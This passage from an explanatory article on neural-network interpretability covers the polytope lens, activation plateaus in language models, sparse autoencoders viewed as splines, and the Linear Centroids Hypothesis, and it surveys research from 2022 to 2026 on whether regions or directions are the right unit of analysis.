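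Whether stable regions follow meaning is less certain. The comparison of similar and dissimilar prompts used only three handpicked pairs of each kind, and the contrast was weaker in the larger Qwen2 models. Among the random pairs, those with the straightest curves consistently shared their last token, while those with the sharpest jumps ended in different tokens. Janiak and colleagues take this as support for a link with meaning. However, one of the straight pairs matches a phrase about Oak playing "Jockey to the" with one about furniture that "barely paid the", and these have little in common besides the word "the". After only one layer, the regions may mostly separate words. Janiak and colleagues also call their evidence about size indirect, because they did not measure the size or number of the regions. They had seen similar results in several other model families, but not in Google's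 open Gemma models.

### What happens at the edge of a plateau

The flat parts of these curves are also called activation plateaus. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) notes that they surround the activations GPT-2 produces but not random points from the same distribution. An average over all of activation space, such as a count of polytopes, would therefore miss them.

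In *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) looked for the parts of GPT-2 Large that create the plateaus. Holding the attention blocks' output constant along the path between two prompts made little difference, but doing the same to the MLP blocks removed the plateaus completely. The plateaus also survived almost unchanged in a version of the model without LayerNorm, though that version was first trained with LayerNorm and only later fine-tuned to work without it. Both results favour the polytope lens, since the MLP neurons are what divide the space into polytopes.

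Shinkle and Heimersheim then ran essentially the 2022 density test on a language model. Because GPT-2 uses GELU, they counted a neuron as on when its output was positive. At each small step along the path, they counted the neurons that switched and divided by the distance the MLP's input had moved. This catches most of the neurons that switch and then switch back, which a comparison of the endpoints misses. In nearly all layers, the density rose where the output jumped, an increase they call medium-sized. It showed no such rise for a pair of prompts without a plateau. The derivatives of the MLP blocks also spiked at the jump, so the layers became more sensitive to their input where more neurons switched.

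This is probably the best evidence so far that polytope boundaries cluster at places that matter in a language model. But it comes from one model and a few example prompts, and concerns changes in output, which are only a stand-in for changes in meaning. Shinkle and Heimersheim suggest future work on OPT, a family of language models that does use ReLU and would allow an exact count.

If plateaus were all that mattered, directions might seem dispensable. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found otherwise. They studied six models with up to 9 billion parameters, and found plateaus in all of them, including Gemma-2-9B, so the earlier exception does not extend to every Gemma model. They rotated an activation in an early layer towards a chosen direction until the effect near the end of the model passed a threshold. They then did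 the same for mixtures of two directions. Let $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ be the angles at which the plateau breaks for each direction alone, and let $\varphi$ set the proportions of the mixture. They fitted the angle $\alpha$ for the mixture with

$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^{p}+\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^{p}=1 .$$

If $p=2$, a mixture breaks the plateau as easily as a pure direction, after adjusting for the model's sensitivity to each, and if $p$ is larger, the mixture needs a bigger push. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built candidate feature directions from pairs of prompts that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". In Gemma-2-9B, the median $p$ was 2.30 for these directions and 2.02 for random ones. When the model is equally sensitive to both directions, $p=2.3$ means an even mixture needs a push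 about 5% bigger than a pure direction does. The effect is modest, but $p$ stayed above 2 in all six models and fell towards 2 as the researchers rotated the directions away from the candidates.

On this evidence, the shape of a stable region depends on feature directions, so an account of language models may need both regions and directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think the result is a sign that models correct interference while staying sensitive to real features. They say plateaus could instead reflect general robustness from training, or a tendency to return stray activations to the surface where typical ones lie. This last explanation would not require a feature to have the same direction everywhere.

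### Regions without neuron boundaries

Several groups in 2026 kept the idea that a region carries meaning but stopped using neurons to define it. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Ma and Wolfinger, 2026) starts at a model's last step, where every token in the vocabulary gets a score, and defines a concept as the set of final activations for which one token scores highest. These sets are convex with flat sides, so they are also polytopes, but there is only one per token. "Dog" is a single region, and "pet" is a union of regions. Each region matches a meaning by construction, as long as a concept is something the model could output as its next token. The paper also traces earlier activations to these regions. It treats attention as a jump between piecewise-linear paths, which is one answer to the question about transformers that Black and colleagues left open.

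Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, instead look at where the activations lie. They describe the activation space of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B as thousands of overlapping clouds, each with a centre and ten local directions. They tested whether the centres and local directions could isolate a particular piece of information inside Gemma, so that changing it changed the model's answer. For the continent a place belongs to, the centres alone did as well as the full description, with about 86% accuracy. For the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question, dropping the local directions cut accuracy from 80% to 39%. Some information seems to depend on which region an activation is in, and some on where it lies within that region. This is close to the 2022 idea that directions are valid only locally, although there is no established link between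 the edges of these clouds and the places where neurons switch.

*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) uses a simpler method. Each activation joins the region of the nearest stored example, or starts a new region if no example is close enough. On a benchmark of 500 concepts, the best set of regions scored 0.937 at telling texts with a concept from texts without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The comparable score for a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large dictionary of directions, was 0.911. But the test scores a text by how closely its activations align with a region's average, so in practice it uses each region as a direction.

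Making the regions smaller improved the score only up to a point. It rose from 0.889 with 226 regions to 0.937 with 5,796, then fell to 0.930 with 18,674. Rumbelow explains why finer regions fail to isolate features. Large regions might separate colour words by colour, smaller ones by colour and language, and still smaller ones by colour, language and grammatical role, but no region represents language alone. Separating every combination of ten colours, two languages and three roles takes 60 regions, while giving each colour, language and role its own direction would take 15 directions.

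## How does the polytope lens relate to superposition and sparse dictionaries?

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic treat a feature as a direction, even when a network has more features than dimensions. They say that understanding a network in superposition requires either removing the superposition or finding a sparse overcomplete basis, also called a dictionary. A dictionary lists more directions than there are dimensions, and only a few of them are active on any input. Black and colleagues agreed that finding a dictionary is a crucial step, but argued that even a complete one would leave part of the computation unexplained.

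### Interference with a perfect dictionary

Suppose we already know every feature direction $d_i$ and how strongly each is active, so that $x=\sum_i a_i d_i$. A later neuron with weights $w$ and bias $b$ receives

$$w\cdot x+b=\sum_i a_i\,(w\cdot d_i)+b .$$

Every active feature that overlaps with $w$ adds to this sum, and the sum alone decides whether the neuron turns on.

For example, suppose five features share three dimensions. Fur is (1, 0, 0), grass is (0.6, 0.8, 0), bark is (0.6, 0, 0.8), and the other two are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A later neuron, meant to detect fur, computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-0.7)$.

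| Active features, each at strength 1 | $x$ | $x_1-0.7$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| fur | (1, 0, 0) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| grass | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | −0.1 | 0 |
| bark | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | −0.1 | 0 |
| grass and bark | (1.2, 0.8, 0.8) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The dictionary gives the right decomposition here, because grass plus bark is the sparsest way to write (1.2, 0.8, 0.8). But the neuron responds more strongly to grass with bark than to fur. If grass becomes 0.1 stronger, the output doesn't change when grass is alone, but rises by 0.06 when bark is also active. The effect of the grass direction on this neuron therefore depends on which other features are active. This is what Black and colleagues mean when they say nonlinearities force us to use local bases instead of a global one.

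The sum for one neuron is easy to work out, but a dictionary of 1,000 entries with ten active at a time allows about $2.6\times10^{23}$ combinations, and each could switch a different set of neurons. Black and colleagues wanted a description that would let a person predict the network's behaviour without running it.

They allowed that a dictionary might still be enough if interference is always negligible on the inputs the network actually receives. In the example, grass and bark can't set off the fur detector if they never occur together, because neither can do so by itself.

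We can't easily predict whether real networks meet this condition. Two random directions in 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 small's residual stream, typically overlap by about 0.04, so ten active features of strength 1 would add interference of roughly 0.1. That may be small enough to ignore, but learned directions are not random, and features that occur together may overlap more than most. Some of a layer's thousands of neurons will also be close to their thresholds, where even small interference could switch them on or off. The plateaus around real activations in language models suggest that later layers absorb at least some small errors.

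Elhage and colleagues use "polytope" in a different sense, for the regular shapes that feature directions form in their toy models. The directions seem to repel each other, which reduces interference. Five features in two dimensions, for instance, can point to the corners of a pentagon. Each corner is a feature direction that one can read off the model's weights, and the inside of the shape has no special role. The polytope lens instead studies the regions inside polytopes.

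### The decomposition problem

The main drawback of the polytope lens is that it doesn't break an activation into parts. A reader on LessWrong asked how it would handle a photograph of a duck on a sunny day. If features are directions, one could find a "sunny day" vector and add it to the activation for a duck, whereas the polytope lens places the photograph in a region for ducks on sunny days.

Black and colleagues compare sorting activations into $N$ clusters to having a dictionary of $N$ entries, only one of which can be active at a time. Every combination of features then needs its own cluster, as in Rumbelow's example of colour words. They concede that clustering "clearly isn't optimal" for this purpose, but argue that if every combination of features interacts with the thresholds in its own way, then every combination behaves like a separate feature. They also expected these interactions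 to have some structure that researchers could learn to describe.

They suggested looking for an overcomplete basis among the spline codes instead of clustering them. The reader had guessed something similar, that pictures of sunny days might share a subset of neurons in the same on-off state, and that switching those neurons in the duck's code might make the picture sunnier. Sharkey replied that because a code can cover several layers, a direction among codes would be roughly a direction in "pathway-space". If different directions involved different neurons, one could understand the network by adding the directions together. But he strongly expected the directions to interact, and had no solution for that.

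The fur detector's digit is 0 for grass and 0 for bark but 1 for the two together, so adding the separate codes gives 0 instead of 1. The sum is too high when two features each turn the same neuron on, because their digits add up to 2 and a code has only 0s and 1s.

Black and colleagues hoped that such a basis would help describe what they call representational flow. Two photographs of cats may be far apart as lists of pixels, and the network has to bring them together in a later layer. It may also have to separate two inputs that start close together. The network can do both by applying different affine maps in different polytopes. A good decomposition would split this movement into modules that a person could study one at a time, but the paper doesn't construct such a decomposition.

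### Sparse autoencoders are splines too

Sparse autoencoders became the standard way to learn a dictionary from a network's activations. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a long code $z$ that is mostly zeros, and the decoder rebuilds $x$ from the dictionary directions, which are the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}} .$$

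Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises activity in the code.

The encoder is a layer of ReLU neurons, so the polytope construction applies to it. Let $S$ be the set of active entries, and let $P_S$ be the diagonal matrix of ones and zeros that records them. Then

$$\hat{x}=A_S\,x+c_S,\qquad A_S=W_{\text{dec}}P_SW_{\text{enc}},\qquad c_S=b_{\text{dec}}+W_{\text{dec}}P_S\,b_{\text{enc}} .$$

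As long as the same entries are active, the reconstruction is one affine map, so the set $S$ is in effect a spline code. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that this also holds for the common variants JumpReLU, which zeroes everything below a chosen threshold, and TopK, which keeps only the $K$ largest entries. It adds that the inputs that activate a given entry form a union of regions where $S$ is constant. With plain ReLU, this union is one side of a hyperplane.

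Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025), in *SplInterp*, take the spline view further. (Randall Balestriero, whose spline theory Black and colleagues used, is one of the team.) They prove that the regions of a TopK autoencoder form a power diagram, which divides space by distance to a set of centres, with a correction for each centre. Let $w_i$ be row $i$ of the encoder and $b_i$ its bias. Take $w_i$ as the centre and $\alpha_i=2b_i+\lVert w_i\rVert^2$ as the correction, and the corrected distance is

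$$\lVert x-w_i\rVert^2-\alpha_i=\lVert x\rVert^2-2\,(w_i\cdot x+b_i).$$

The term $\lVert x\rVert^2$ is the same for every entry, so the $K$ largest entries correspond to the $K$ nearest centres. A dictionary of directions therefore also sorts activations by location.

Budd and colleagues also make the comparison with clustering exact. If an autoencoder assigns each region a single fixed point, its reconstruction error is the quantity that k-means clustering minimises. Sparse autoencoders generalise this by letting the reconstruction vary within a region and letting regions share dictionary entries.

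Sharing directions across regions makes sparse autoencoders less accurate than they could be. Budd and colleagues show that the best piecewise affine autoencoder would give each region its own average and its own set of local directions. In their test on 100 points drawn from three clusters in a plane, the TopK autoencoder had a smaller error than k-means but a larger one than k-means with one local direction per cluster. But in the best piecewise affine autoencoder, the third entry of the code in one region would be unrelated to the third entry in another. A sparse autoencoder gives up some accuracy so that each entry can keep the same meaning everywhere. This is the decomposition problem again, and it helps explain why researchers preferred dictionaries to regions.

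None of this shows that dictionaries recover the polytopes of the network under study. The boundaries in these results belong to the autoencoder, which is trained to reconstruct activations without information about how later layers use them. They may therefore be far from where the network's own neurons switch on or off.

A sparse dictionary can behave like a set of regions. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) describes an experiment in which ReLU autoencoders learned to reconstruct points on a circle, a simple manifold (a curve or surface inside a larger space). The autoencoders could reduce their loss slightly by tiling the circle with more entries, each active less often. In practice, autoencoders that do this might use many entries for one curved feature and miss rarer features.

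### What the authors did next

In December 2022, three months after the polytope post, Sharkey and two of his co-authors, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, published an interim report on using sparse autoencoders to take features out of superposition. Sharkey also co-wrote *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2024). The polytope post had called for an overcomplete basis as well as polytopes, so this wasn't quite a reversal, but the work on dictionaries left out the polytopes.

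Millidge went further towards treating features as directions. In *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear* (Millidge, 2023), a post he calls "pretty speculative" at the start, he lists more than a dozen observations that linear methods work surprisingly well. For example, people can move smoothly between images in a generator's internal space, merge models by averaging their weights, and often erase a concept by removing a linear subspace. In the comments, he estimated that networks' feature representations are about "90% linear", but called the number completely uncalibrated.

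Millidge guessed that a nonlinear encoder maps a network's input into an internal space where adding and scaling vectors mostly works, and that a nonlinear decoder maps out of it. This can be true of a network full of polytopes, since it doesn't require the output to be a linear function of the input, which it clearly isn't. But Black and colleagues had written that their lens might offer relatively little if networks mainly use linear representations, so Millidge's guess, if right, removes much of the reason for using it. He also thought that solving superposition would leave few other obstacles to a full mechanistic understanding, whereas the 2022 paper had argued that a dictionary would still leave the thresholds to explain.

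One commenter argued that interference favours linear features. A network in superposition has many features active at once, so whatever reads one feature has to tolerate interference from the others. If a feature's effect depended sharply on its current level, a little interference could change the result, so linear features should be more robust. The commenter suspected there was a proof but didn't have one. Another commenter called the circumstantial evidence a non sequitur, and a third pointed to work on concept erasure that found nonlinear components in how models encode concepts. Millidge himself raised the possibility that people find linear features because those are the only ones they can recognise.

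Sparse dictionaries soon drew criticism too. Budd and colleagues cite work at Google DeepMind in which sparse autoencoders did worse than simple linear classifiers on a practical task. They also cite a finding by Heap and colleagues (2025) that autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights yield features that score about as well for interpretability as those from trained models. A reader had raised a similar objection to polytopes in 2022, pointing out that random networks have them too.

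In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) treat the choice of unit as unsettled. They ask how best to divide a network "at its joints", the same phrase that opens the polytope paper, and state that current decomposition methods lack solid theoretical foundations.

Sharkey's next projects split up a network's weights instead of its activations. These include *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025). The aim is to write the weights as a sum of simple components, so that the network needs only a few of them for any one input. Like the polytope lens, this describes what the network does to an input, but it lets inputs in different regions share components instead of giving each region a separate map.

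### The Linear Centroids Hypothesis

In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) try to keep both directions and local maps. They object that ordinary feature directions describe where an activation lies but not what the network does next. Two groups of inputs may be easy to tell apart at one layer, but if a later layer sends both to the same point, the difference doesn't affect the output. They call a characteristic that a network encodes but doesn't use a spurious feature.

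They replace each activation with a vector computed from the local map. Choose a part of the network, and let $J(x)$ be its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. The centroid is the sum of the Jacobian's rows:

$$\mu(x)=J(x)^{\top}\mathbf{1}.$$

The centroid is the gradient of the sum of the outputs, so computing it doesn't require building the whole matrix $J$. In a ReLU network, $J$ is the matrix $A$ of the polytope that contains $x$, and all points in the polytope have the same centroid. In a smooth network such as a transformer, the centroid changes from point to point and describes the local map only approximately.

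In the two-neuron network from the first section, regions 00, 10, 01 and 11 have centroids (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1), respectively. The term "centroid" comes from power diagrams, and a centroid need not lie in its own region. For example, the centroid of region 01 is (1, 1), which lies in region 10.

The hypothesis is that a network represents features as linear directions among its centroids. If crossing a boundary switches on one neuron and changes $A$ by $uv^{\top}$, the centroid moves by a multiple of $v$, which is perpendicular to the boundary. For example, from region 10 to region 11, it moves by (1, 1), at right angles to the line $x_1+x_2=3$. Walker and colleagues prove that if the centroids of successive regions lie on a line, the boundaries between them must be parallel. They interpret a line of centroids as a sign that the network has stacked many boundaries along the edge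 of a feature. This is close to the 2022 prediction that boundaries gather where meaning changes.

A centroid loses information. For example, a map with rows (2, 1) and (0, 0) has the same centroid as region 11, though it sends everything to the first output. Walker and colleagues also leave out each region's radius, the second quantity that defines a power diagram, and suggest it for future work.

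Their most direct test used pictures of clothing, coloured in ten colours. They varied how closely the colour matched the type of clothing, and trained five networks at each of six levels. They then trained linear classifiers to read the colour from either the activations or the centroids of each network's final layers. The classifiers could read the colour from the activations even when it was useless for the task, but could read it from the centroids only to the extent that it helped with the task. This is good evidence that centroids reflect what a network uses, at least in small networks with one planted feature.

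The other experiments cover more realistic models:

- **Image models.** Sparse autoencoders trained on centroids from DINOv2, a large vision model, gave codes that were better for classifying new images than codes from activations. More of the dictionary was active on those images, and its entries matched entries from the newer DINOv3 more closely.
- **GPT-2 Large.** Walker and colleagues ranked neurons by how much changing each one altered the centroid, using a prompt that called for the word "an". A neuron that earlier researchers had already linked to "an" came out at about the 99.8th percentile. A layer of this model has 5,120 neurons, so roughly ten ranked above it.
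- **Llama-3.1-8B.** They built a classifier to separate likely from unlikely words and applied it to true and false statements. It transferred better when they built it from centroids.

The language model results are harder to interpret than the colour test. The GPT-2 experiment checks one neuron whose role was already known. The Llama classifier learned only about likelihood, so its success may mean that centroids mix likelihood with truth. Walker and colleagues instead take it as evidence that centroids capture the act of producing a true statement. Extracting centroids from Llama was also slower, taking 2,329 seconds compared with 470 for activations.

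The main advantage of centroids for the polytope lens is that they are ordinary vectors, so researchers can train a sparse autoencoder on them directly and get a dictionary of local maps. This comes close to the basis among spline codes that Black and colleagues wanted, and it avoids adding strings of ones and zeros. Walker and colleagues build on the same spline theory but do not cite the polytope paper. It is still unclear whether adding two centroid features predicts what a network does when both are present, a difficulty Sharkey expected with codes.

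### The units in use in 2026

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, lists four things that researchers mean by "feature": single neurons, linear directions, entries in a learned dictionary, and components of a circuit (a part of the network that carries out a particular task). It calls dictionary entries the dominant current usage and does not list polytopes.

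In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a feature more broadly, as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and affects how the model expresses it. Their examples are directions and low-dimensional manifolds. They regard linear representation as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and cite several counterexamples. They do not cite the polytope paper, although a group of neighbouring polytopes could meet their definition. The survey also covers methods that use learned transformations, rather than features in the activations, as the unit of analysis, so researchers still describe networks by the maps they apply, but under other names.
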